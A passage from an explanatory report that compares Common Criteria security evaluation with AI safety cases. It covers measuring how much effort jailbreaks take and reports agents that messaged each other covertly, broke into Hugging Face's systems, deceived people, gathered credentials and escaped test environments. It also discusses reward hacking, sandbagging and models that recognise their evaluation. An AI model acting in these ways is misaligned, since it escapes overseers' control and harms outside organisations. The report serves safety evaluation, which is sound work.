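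Maintenance does not always remove the flaw either. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates issued after a vulnerability had become public. One developer had changed the instructions to tell users to keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Several others argued that the vulnerability lay outside the evaluated part of the product. Some of those arguments may be correct, but buyers cannot check them because the developers gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

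AI adds to the pressure because it helps attackers find a flaw by comparing the versions of a program from before and after its repair. Two officials from Italy's cybersecurity agency warn in ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* that attackers with AI can do this in minutes. Anyone who waits months for the repaired version to be certified is then using a product whose flaw is effectively public. The ICCC programme included talks on a standard method for managing patches and on a proposed move away from "certify before patching". Such a move seems overdue. A scheme could evaluate in advance how the developer makes and tests repairs, then let customers install urgent ones while the laboratory checks them.

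### Evaluators have AI too

Defenders have better tools too. CERT-EU built AI agents from publicly available models to test software for weaknesses, and reports that they consistently find real, exploitable flaws. The agents also write fixes. In January 2026, the developers of OpenSSL, the encryption library that the hospital program might use, announced 12 vulnerabilities. An AI system from the company AISLE had found all of them, in code that people had examined closely for years.

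Evaluators often have the source code and design documents, so they could gain more from such tools than attackers do. An agent could read every line of the hospital program and test every page without a login, which would make the laboratory less likely to overlook the scanned letters. Fewer certified products would then have undiscovered flaws. CERT-EU also expects software to become more secure in the long run as developers fix old mistakes.

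Developers also have to check every report and make sure that each repair does not break something else, while an attacker needs only one attack that works and can ignore false alarms. One organisation told ENISA that its confirmed vulnerabilities rose from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the same quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day with the newest AI tools. Laboratories have to produce results that others can repeat, which is difficult when an AI agent may take a different route each time. In ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026), a German laboratory promised examples of both successes and failures with AI.

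Security rules can prevent the best tools from being used on the products that most need them. A Qualcomm engineer points out in ICCC's *Evolving CC for the AI Era* (2026) that sites handling the most sensitive designs must stay isolated from outside networks, which effectively bars them from using cloud services and advanced AI. The rules exist to prevent leaks of design secrets, which would themselves lower a product's rating. Models run on site would avoid the conflict, but they may be less capable than cloud models.

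Physical attacks will probably change less than attacks on software. An agent can't cut open a YubiKey, and it could not have shortened the seven hours that Roche needed to record 1,000 signatures from his smartcard. But the longest part of his project was working out the details of Infineon's algorithm from such recordings, and an agent might do much of that faster. If AI had let a proficient person find the attack within a week, identification would score 7 points instead of 14 (2 for time, 2 for expertise and 3 for equipment). Exploitation would still score 9 in the fast case, because the next thief needs the antenna, the oscilloscope and the victim's device. The total would fall from 23 to 16, which is enough to resist a basic attacker but far below the 31 points that AVA_VAN.5 requires.

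## Measuring the effort needed to defeat an AI model's misuse safeguards

Companies that release AI models expect some users to ask for help with weapons or computer attacks. They train the models to refuse, and many also filter inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a method of getting past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Testers keep finding jailbreaks, so developers can't honestly claim that misuse is impossible, but they can claim that it takes more effort than the people they worry about will put in. Similarly, a certified product may contain weaknesses that only attackers stronger than those it was certified to resist could exploit.

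A developer does not need this claim if its model is not capable enough to be dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates inability cases, which argue that the model could not give dangerous help even if it tried, from control cases, which depend on safeguards. AI developers call both safety cases, although an argument that safeguards resist deliberate misuse is a security case.

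### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write out a control case for an imaginary developer. The developer trains its assistant to refuse, blocks harmful requests and answers with separate programs, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts and closes known jailbreaks every 24 hours. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a threshold. Four claims do most of the work:

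- The assistant could raise the harm that far only by helping novices along one known route. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.
- Tests of the safeguards give a cautious estimate of the risk over the next month.
- The developer will reduce the risk within a month if the estimate approaches the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

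The tests turn effort into a number:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered.
2. Paid testers try to get the answers. Graders mark each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards.
3. The developer plots how many requests each tester has fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their records whenever it would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get round a ban.
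4. The developer combines the curves and extends them to longer periods. The result is E(r), the time a person needs to evade the safeguards for r requests.

The testers should be more skilled on average than the novices, know at least as much about the safeguards, and earn large sums for defeating them. They should not own shares in the developer.

A second calculation, called an uplift model, converts the time into harm:

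risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates the risk with the protected assistant and subtracts the risk with no assistant. Clymer and colleagues' printed formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This must be a slip, because safeguards would then always appear to bring the risk below what it was before the assistant existed.

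Safeguards reduce p(t) by slowing people down. If a novice would make Q requests a day without them, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose ten novices a year each spend 60 days trying to build a computer virus that would do $100 million of damage. Without an AI assistant, each has a 1% chance of success. With an unprotected assistant, the chance is 2% after 30 days and 5% after 60. Each novice makes two requests a day, and evading safeguards adds half a day to each request. Sixty requests then take 60 days instead of 30, so a novice who gives up after 60 days has a 2% chance of success instead of 5%.

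| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected damage a year | Increase due to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | $10 million | None |
| Unprotected assistant | 5% | $50 million | $40 million |
| Protected assistant | 2% | $20 million | $10 million |

If the threshold is $15 million, the developer can release the protected assistant. But if someone finds a universal jailbreak after one day's work, the other 59 days go almost as well as they would without safeguards, and the increase returns to nearly $40 million. The total hours of work matter less than whether people have to repeat that work for every request.

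The imaginary developer prepares for this by continuing the tests after release, paying rewards for reported jailbreaks, and buying jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might pay. The price is a good check on the testers' figures, since it hardly matters that testers needed 200 hours to find a jailbreak if anyone can buy one for $50. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk passed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within one month was fast enough. A one-month response would be far too slow for harm that takes only a few days to cause, and they leave that problem open.

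Unlike Littlewood and colleagues, the hypothetical developer also estimates how much effort attackers will make, but bases the estimate on surveys of experts. Expert assessment is also the only evidence that the harmful requests are representative and that the uplift model is conservative. The model assumes that a new jailbreak does not change the number of attempts, but news of one could easily attract more people to try. Clymer and colleagues call the model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and accept that some of its assumptions are false. The claim that there is only one dangerous route is another completeness claim and is just as hard to test.

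### What testers have had to spend

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests on more than 30 systems, including models released up to October 2025. The institute's testers pose as attackers and record how much expert time they need to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one in every system they tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, shows how much the time needed depends on the subject of the request.

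FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures this effort in money instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports July tests, run under identical conditions, of four leading models' safeguards against helping with chemical, biological and computer attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds for each of 54 models.

| Measure | Less resistant | More resistant |
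|---|---|---|
| Expert time, biological misuse, two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Expert time, one model, different subjects | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Cost of finding a universal jailbreak, July 2026 | About $58 for one model and $278 for another | None found below an estimated $14,000 for two models |
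| Chance of success per attempt, chemical misuse, November 2026 | 5.7% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is real progress, but it was measured on one of the most heavily defended subjects. The UK AI Security Institute found much less progress on other subjects and at some other companies. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into the safeguards.

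Davies estimates that models with open weights, which anyone can download and alter, are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer can't repair copies it no longer controls. That would leave little to measure in a safety case of the kind described above.

The July results for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are lower limits on the cost of breaking them with FAR.AI's tools. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the full report, warns that passing does not guarantee security, because the tests used a sample of common attacks. FAR.AI's tests, like prescribed checks under the Common Criteria, allow fair comparisons between models, while the institute's experts can invent an attack for the specific model they are testing.

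Gray Swan's percentages are small, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who finds something that works will use it again, while one who keeps failing may lose the account long before the fiftieth try. One success may also get the attacker an answer to only one question, which is much less useful than a universal jailbreak.

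A developer could improve all these figures by making the model refuse nearly everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index that also rewards models for answering harmless requests. A safeguards case should also state how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a developer losing customers to these refusals will want to loosen the filters.

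### Scoring a seven-hour jailbreak

The institute's two attacks on biological safeguards can be scored unofficially with the general Common Criteria table. The ten-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, so a proficient person could probably have carried it out. The seven-hour attack was new, and developing it required an expert.

| Factor | Ten-minute attack | Seven-hour attack |
|---|---|---|
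| Elapsed time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 3 | 6 |

Both totals are in the Basic band, so both models would fail at every level, even though one took about 40 times as much work to defeat. With the other factors unchanged, the safeguards would have to take an expert more than two weeks to defeat to reach the 10 points that the lowest level requires. The model that took seven hours to defeat would also fail under the smartcard table, which gives the attack about 7 points for finding the method and 2 for repeating it, but requires 16.

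This seems harsh but is mostly right for a universal jailbreak, because somebody who plans to work on a weapon for months will not give up over one lost day. The main objection is that an expert took the seven hours, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. But a novice who gets the finished method from somebody else does not have to develop it.

The table doesn't account well for repairs. Tangem cannot update its cards, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix a jailbreak for every user at once. A shared jailbreak takes almost no effort to use, but it may work for only a few days. A useful rating would include how long the method is likely to keep working. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe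 and reliable way to tell them. Some jailbreaks may last simply because the people who found them did not report them.

Frequent repairs also make it hard to tell which product the rating describes. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues updates its safeguards every day, so a Common Criteria certificate for one exact build would be out of date within a day. New models also arrive quickly. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and by mid-November Gray Swan was reporting on GPT-6.2 Astra.

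Success is also harder to define for a jailbreak than for a guessed PIN, which either opens the account or doesn't, because a jailbroken model may give an answer that is vague, partly wrong or too technical for a novice to follow. The institute's testers measured whether the model complied, not whether the answer would help anyone do harm. According to a summary by PulseAugur, Daniel Zhu and colleagues found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) that advanced jailbreaks reduce leading models' abilities very little, although some researchers had hoped that complicated jailbreaks would make a model less capable.

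Measurement is also difficult because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) therefore argue in *AVISE* that a single run of a test is not enough. In their own 25-case test, a second language model judges whether each case succeeded. Its judgments were 92% accurate, so about two in each run would be wrong. All nine models they tested were vulnerable to some degree.

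Software engineers can rule out most buffer overflows by using a programming language that checks lengths automatically, and an evaluator can confirm that they did. No known design does the same for jailbreaks. An evaluator of an AI model can only report how long people searched for jailbreaks and what they found, so the argument that the safeguards are secure depends entirely on the quality of that search.

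### Severity scores that hardly vary

Security teams might prefer to give jailbreaks ordinary severity scores. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tried this with 56 published attacks on language models. They took eight from each of seven types, which included jailbreaks and attacks that steal a model or tamper with its training. They scored the attacks with CVSS, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC. DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating score factors such as damage and attacker skill out of 10, and SSVC uses a decision tree to show how urgently to fix a flaw.

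Three language models scored every attack. The researchers averaged the scores and checked the reasoning. They then measured how much each factor varied across attacks, because a factor that barely varies cannot help rank them.

| System | Factor | Result over the 56 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Attack vector | "Network" for 55 |
| SSVC | State of exploitation | A demonstration existed for 53 |
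| DREAD | Damage | Mostly 7, 8 or 9 out of 10 |
| DREAD | Ease of discovery | Mostly 5 or 6 out of 10 |
| OWASP | Attacker's skill | Usually 6 or 7 out of 10 |
| CVSS | Attack complexity | More varied than the other CVSS factors |

The result for attack vector is convincing, because people normally reach an online model over a network. The same problem affected the attack-potential scores above, where knowledge, access and equipment were all zero. The narrow range of the scores out of 10 is weaker evidence. Averaging three scores pulls the results towards the middle, and language models may give similar scores to quite different attacks. One model gave two attacks identical scores until the researchers asked for distinct ones, but that request could also create differences that were not there.

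Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method on nine ordinary software flaws with official scores, and the models' scores matched the official ones on every CVSS factor for seven flaws. But the official scores were public, so they may have been in the models' training data. Having a panel of human experts score even ten of the attacks would be a better test.

They suggest finer steps for attack complexity, a factor for how often an attack succeeds, and categories of harm that suit language models, such as misinformation, but they do not propose a new scale. The success factor would also account for luck, which the Common Criteria table leaves out.

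### Attempts at a better scale

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) includes attack success rates in a risk score for systems that use machine learning. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about one kind of attacker, such as an employee or a customer. Software then calculates the score from the attacker's skills and resources, the possible damage and each attack's published success rates. In six trials, including one on an email security system, the scores agreed closely with expert opinion. Relying on published rates is a weakness for language models, though, because a rate measured on last year's model may be wrong for its replacement.

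A proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is closer to what developers of language models need. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the proposal grades jailbreaks by how much capability the user gains, how wide a range of requests they cover and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria allow for partial success and distinguish a universal jailbreak from a narrow one. They seem to describe what the next user gets from a jailbreak more than how hard it was to discover. This suits a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a safety case also needs to account for the effort of discovery.

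Other groups are trying to standardise the tests. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces a "Resilience Gap", the difference between how safely a model responds normally and how safely it responds under attack. A small gap can be misleading, since a model that already answers many harmful requests can't become much less safe under attack. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards sets a minimum that every leading model should meet. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how much stronger they should become as models improve. It makes seven recommendations for reaching agreement.

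The Common Criteria community is working on the same problem through the project, presented in Rome, to adapt attack potential to deep learning. A protection profile for language models would have to define which requests are forbidden, how helpful an answer must be to count as a breach, and which changes to a model require a new evaluation. Certifying a single build would be of little use to the buyer of a model that changes every week. It would make more sense to evaluate how the developer searches for jailbreaks and how quickly it fixes them, and to publish the latest measurement of attack effort with its date and the skill of the testers.

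## When the AI system under evaluation may itself be the attacker

A company that lets a model write its software and run its experiments must consider what the model might do on its own, as well as what people might use it for. The top claim of the safety case then becomes that the system will not cause serious harm even if its goals oppose its developers' goals.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a February 2026 safety case for Claude Opus 4.6, calls this danger sabotage. A model with wide access inside an organisation might distort the results of safety research, leave a flaw in important code for a later model to exploit, or tamper with its successors' training data. It might do so because it pursues dangerous goals, either consistently or only in certain situations, or because it makes an innocent mistake when the stakes are high.

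In Common Criteria terms, the model is the threat agent, and the evaluated product is everything the company puts around it, such as access controls, monitoring and human review. But the points table for rating attack potential suits an attacker who has to get in from outside.

### Scoring the model

Suppose a company uses a model to write most of its code, and a separate program checks every change for signs of tampering. Evaluators want to know how much effort it would take to weaken the checking program without anyone noticing.

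| Factor | Human outsider | Model that already works on the company's code |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Five weeks: 7 | Under a week, with many copies: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Learned in training: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Sensitive design documents: 7 | Supplied by the company: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Three weeks inside the company's network (moderate): 4 | Comes with the job (unlimited): 0 |
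| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 24 | 1 |

The outsider needs high attack potential. The model's total is only 1 because its column counts only what the model would still have to obtain. An evaluator might object that the attack requires an expert and sensitive documents no matter who carries it out. The evaluator can then score the attacker instead, as developers do when they use the table to choose a level. A model with the skills of multiple experts (8), sensitive knowledge (7) and more than a month of access (10) has 25 points, which is beyond the strongest attacker that any AVA_VAN level covers. Either way, the company could not claim that its checking program resists the model.

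**Time.** Evaluators measure elapsed time by the clock. This works for people because nobody can easily hire and brief 10,000 experts for a week. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them had worked the whole time, that would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work. The true figure is lower because OpenAI moved many of the agents onto the problem partway through. In the points table, 88 hours counts as "one week" and scores 1 point, while a lone attacker who needed more than six months would score 19.

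In the same project, nearly 100 agents also solved a related problem in about 50 hours. Their 5,000 agent-hours would score 1 point too, although the larger group may have done up to 176 times as much work. A better table would add total effort but keep elapsed time, because extra agents cannot speed up every attack. For example, they cannot shorten the wait for a locked terminal to reopen or for an employee to return from holiday.

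OpenAI also supplied the computing power for its agents, whereas a model acting against its developer would have to get its own without being noticed. It could, for example, pool the work of copies already running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports such pooling in mid-2026, when agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages, share discoveries and divide up tasks.

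**Expertise.** Under the Common Criteria, an attack that needs experts in two quite different fields scores 2 points more than one that needs a single expert, because such a team is harder to assemble. A model has already been trained on all the fields. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) lists threats that range from influencing politicians to developing a pathogen, and the same model could be the attacker in each. Models are better at some of these tasks than others, so evaluators still have to test each skill.

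**Knowledge.** Training gives a model whatever researchers have published about testing and monitoring AI systems, and its work then exposes it to confidential information. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Opus 4.6 for research, model training, security and work on safeguards. A human outsider would have to steal much of this confidential information, and the table would class some of it as sensitive.

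**Window of opportunity.** A thief has to get hold of somebody's YubiKey, but a company has to give its model access for the model to do any work. The access may last for months and extend to thousands of copies. Each copy may have access to only a small part of the company's systems, which is some protection as long as the copies can't share information.

**Equipment.** The operator also supplies the model's equipment. The agents in the Navier–Stokes project could run code and consult a stored copy of the internet. Specialised tools normally add 4 points to an attack's rating, but they add nothing if the model uses them every day.

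### What a developer can still limit

Developers can do little about the model's expertise, because customers pay for it. They can limit the time available for an attack by capping the number of copies of the model and the computing power each copy may use. They can also keep documents about the monitoring system away from the model, although removing published research from its training data is harder.

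They have the most control over access and tools. Window of opportunity is also the only factor that can rule out an attack. Common Criteria gives the example of a building with regular patrols, where an attacker who needs two weeks of access cannot stay undetected for that long. Frequent checks on a model could likewise rule out any attack that takes longer than the interval between checks. The standard adds that this reasoning does not apply to a product that attackers can reach over a network. A model with an internet connection raises a similar problem, because it may be able to continue the attack from a computer that is not checked.

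Monitoring is also useless if nobody acts on the results. One OpenAI team noticed the unauthorised messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled a resulting outage in July did not know how far the communication had gone, and the agents later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Most of the security repairs after that summer's incidents restricted access or improved monitoring. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default and to keep access keys outside the test environment. It now blocks outgoing traffic from its own computing clusters unless someone has allowed it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promises in its *Incident Report* (2026) that testers will have to justify giving a model internet access.

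An agent that cannot install software or look things up gets less done every day, while these limits help only if the agent would otherwise have caused harm. A company under pressure from competitors will be tempted to loosen them, so a safety case should state which limits it relies on and who may change them.

### Why motivation becomes the disputed premise

If a capable model has wide access, the five factors give little assurance, and the argument depends on whether the model would attack at all. The points table leaves out motivation. This omission matters little for human attackers. A bank-card manufacturer doesn't have to show that any particular person wants to steal, because among billions of people somebody will.

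Unlike a human attacker's motivation, a model's motivation is a property of the system that the developer built. The developer shaped that motivation through training, can run the model in thousands of invented situations, and can to some extent examine its internal workings. A card manufacturer cannot do these things with the thieves who might attack its cards. If the evidence showed convincingly that a model would never attempt sabotage, its skill at sabotage would matter much less.

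A mistake about motivation would be correspondingly serious. A bank with a few dishonest employees can have a second employee check the work of the first. But copies of one model share the same training, so if one copy would commit sabotage when given the chance, another copy asked to check its work might let the sabotage pass. Multiplying their error rates would be as misleading as it was for the two transfer-checking programs with the same bug.

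### Arguing that the model is not able to do it

A developer can avoid the question of motivation by arguing that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Balesni and colleagues set out this argument for scheming, which they define as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. They divide the risk into three factors:

P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it does)

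If each of the three factors were 10%, the risk would be one in a thousand. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the argument and expect any actual numbers to be unreliable. Each type of argument is meant to show that one factor is small. A model may be unable to scheme, because it cannot work out that its overseers stand in the way of its goals and that it should play along with or evade them. Or it may be able to scheme but unable to do catastrophic damage. The middle factor is whether a model *will* scheme, and in 2024 they considered the science behind it too immature to support a core argument.

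Evidence of inability comes from tests:

1. The developer lists the abilities that a harmful plan would need and how they depend on one another.
2. Testers write tasks for each ability.
3. They run the tasks and estimate how likely the model is to succeed at each.
4. They combine the estimates into a probability for the whole plan.

None of these steps requires anyone to know the model's goals, which is the argument's main advantage. But the first step produces another list that might be incomplete, and the tasks may be easier or harder than real work. Testers also have to get the best performance out of the model, which assumes that it is not sandbagging. A model that cannot devise a harmful plan may still carry one out if somebody has secretly trained it to, so the argument also depends on good security during training.

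The argument was strong when Balesni and colleagues wrote it. The best publicly known agents could reliably work alone only on tasks that take a person up to about half an hour, and developers relied mainly on inability. Anthropic (2025) could still report in its pilot safety case for Claude Opus 4 that the model often made clear mistakes on tasks longer than tens of minutes. In one test, the company gave Opus 4 an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. When the model could reason at length before acting, it always mentioned the secret task in its written reasoning, where a monitor could easily see it.

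By February 2026, Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, though it was not fully reliable. In July, agents broke into another company's systems, and in September they solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The developer of a leading model can no longer plausibly argue that the model lacks the skill to do serious damage if nobody tries to stop it.

One can still argue more narrowly that models cannot carry out long, complicated plans without leaving readable signs of them. Anthropic relied on this argument for Opus 4.6. The summer's incidents partly support it, since the agents wrote down much of their reasoning and investigators could reconstruct what they had done. But OpenAI's investigators first improved their monitoring software with the benefit of hindsight, so the signs may have been much easier to find afterwards. Training a model on its own written reasoning can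 also weaken the argument, because it may teach the model to hide what it is really thinking. Anthropic tries to avoid such training but discovered that it had done it accidentally in a fraction of runs.

### Arguing from evidence about the model's goals

As the argument from inability has weakened, Anthropic has put more weight on the factor that Balesni and colleagues thought too immature. The pilot report of 2025 began with the model's unreliability and its poor deception, and put the absence of consistent dangerous goals third. The report on Opus 4.6 reverses the order. Its main argument has three claims:

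- A model trained by the company's current methods is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across situations.
- Tests, monitoring and some examination of the model's internal workings found no evidence of such goals.
- The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from those tests.

A fourth claim, that the model has limited ability to plan in secret, supports the safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "very low but not negligible".

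Much of the support for the first claim comes from experience. Many people had used earlier Claude models for important work without reporting signs of a persistent hidden goal, and Opus 4.6 resembled its immediate predecessor. Anthropic's researchers had also deliberately tried to create misaligned models. They needed heavy-handed training to give a model a consistent hidden objective, and more training to stop it from readily confessing. Misalignment that arose by accident would therefore probably be less coherent and easier to notice.

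The company also checked whether training might encourage a model to seek power. It had Claude Opus 4.5 read the code for every reinforcement-learning environment, a practice task on which a model earns rewards, and score each from 0 to 100 for how far it might encourage power-seeking. The check failed to run on a few environments, and none of the others scored above 18.

This is more evidence than anyone has about a human attacker's intentions, but it has weaknesses. Experience with earlier models carries over only to similar ones, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a large jump in ability would undermine it. Most of the experiments on deliberately misaligned models used less capable versions of Claude. The second claim, about goals, also depends on the third, about inability, because a clean test result is good evidence about a model's goals only if the model could not have faked it. The pilot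 report had already warned that models might be able to deliberately subvert many of these tests in the relatively near future.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but could have used more analysis in places. METR saw the unredacted version. Other readers have to rely on METR's judgement of the redacted material, much as buyers of a certified smartcard rely on an evaluator who saw details they can't see.

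Anthropic has since raised its risk estimates. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for previous models. In August, the company raised its general rating from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In a later document on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes this increase to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

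Those incidents exposed a gap in the argument. The argument is strongest against a model with one persistent, dangerous goal, and Anthropic admitted in February that its case against misbehaviour in particular situations was weaker. The UK AI Security Institute gave several models internet access and cybersecurity puzzles to solve, with some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. They deceived people to complete the task, though nobody had told them to, and the most serious attempt failed because a person became suspicious. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe other kinds of misbehaviour in simulations, where models secretly changed code, or mislabelled data to influence what happened later.

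Training had more problems than the February report suggested. Anthropic had recognised that reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without properly completing the task, was the most likely route to dangerous goals, but did not consider it a major risk in Opus 4.6. In April the company stopped changing its training environments for about a month while it reviewed them, and flagged more than 10% for problems such as rewarding cheating or setting broken tasks. People had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The earlier check for power-seeking could have missed these problems even if it was perfectly accurate, because an environment can teach a model to cheat without rewarding it for seeking power.

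A developer can also assume that the model is hostile and rely entirely on the safeguards around it. Those safeguards then have to withstand people who know the system well and do their best to defeat them on the model's behalf.

### Does a trained model search for holes?

People disagree about how much a developer should assume about a model's motives, partly because they disagree about whether computer security is the right comparison. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, thinks it is. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), he describes an ordinarily paranoid engineer as one who imagines attacks and adds a defence against each. An engineer with a security mindset instead looks for a design that is safe for a simple reason, with as few assumptions as possible, and then doubts those assumptions. To protect a file of passwords, the first engineer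 might add more locks, while the second stores only scrambled values from which the passwords are hard to recover, so that a stolen file is much less useful.

Yudkowsky's best argument for treating an AI system as a potential attacker is that a system searching hard for ways to achieve a goal will find some that its designers never considered, and a few of these may be dangerous. To the designers, this looks much like an attack, even if the system isn't hostile. He thinks developers should avoid creating anything that looks for ways to harm them, even if they plan to contain it, because their safety would then depend on the search failing.

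Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, responded to this reasoning in 2023 in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argued that computer security is unusual in needing a special mindset, because intelligent opponents are looking for flaws. In his view, a model in training is not such an opponent, because training shapes its goals as well as its abilities, and it has no reason to look for flaws in its own values unless something has already gone wrong. Assuming an attacker from the start therefore assumes the failure that the argument is supposed to establish. Pope also thought that lessons from conventional software might not carry over, because neural networks often tolerate changes that would break an ordinary program.

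The incidents of 2026 are a partial test of both views. If Yudkowsky is right, closing one hole should lead a determined model to look for another, and OpenAI saw this happen. In early July the company rebuilt the system its agents had been using to exchange messages, and the agents found a new way to communicate on the day the rebuilding was finished. The agents also seem to have searched hardest for holes where there was no legitimate way to succeed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

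If Pope is right, the search should depend on training, and better training should reduce it. There is evidence for this too. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model behaved much less badly before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Unlike a bank facing a burglar, a developer seems able to remove much of the attacker's motive for searching by removing the reward for cheating.

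The experiment has limits. Another AI model simulated all the computer systems, so the tested model may have behaved differently than it would in a real network. And Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not trained to cheat, took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that the UK AI Security Institute recorded. Better training may make such behaviour less common but still not rare enough for a model that runs millions of times a day.

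Pope's objection therefore does not justify dropping the security mindset. Agents pursuing ordinary tasks searched for holes and found several that skilled engineers had missed, so a developer who relies on a barrier should assume that the model will test it, whatever its motives. But Pope better explains where the danger came from in these cases. The agents were mostly trying to finish their tasks, and nothing suggests that they began with a plan against their developers. Changing the training can change a model's motives, so developers should not treat them as fixed and unknowable, as they might treat those of a foreign intelligence service.

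The most troubling observation, which fits neither view neatly, is that some of OpenAI's agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Nobody had rewarded them for that goal, and they picked it up from one another within days. A safety case based on tests of one model working alone would not have covered this behavior.

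## Evidence from a system that may recognise or influence its own evaluation

Evaluators normally assume that a product behaves the same way for them as for anyone else. If the hospital program rejects all 1,000 malformed names they send it, they do not suspect that it recognised them and checked more carefully. The program may contain mistakes that its developer overlooked, but it does nothing to hide them. A safety case that relies on a model's test results needs the same assumption. That assumption has already failed for much simpler machines, and it is less secure when the model might be the attacker.

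### The Volkswagen road tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel car emissions on real roads. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 with portable measuring equipment and drove them over set routes. The project award was about $69,000, according to slides by CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre.

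*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) reports that, on the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars met the limit in the laboratory.

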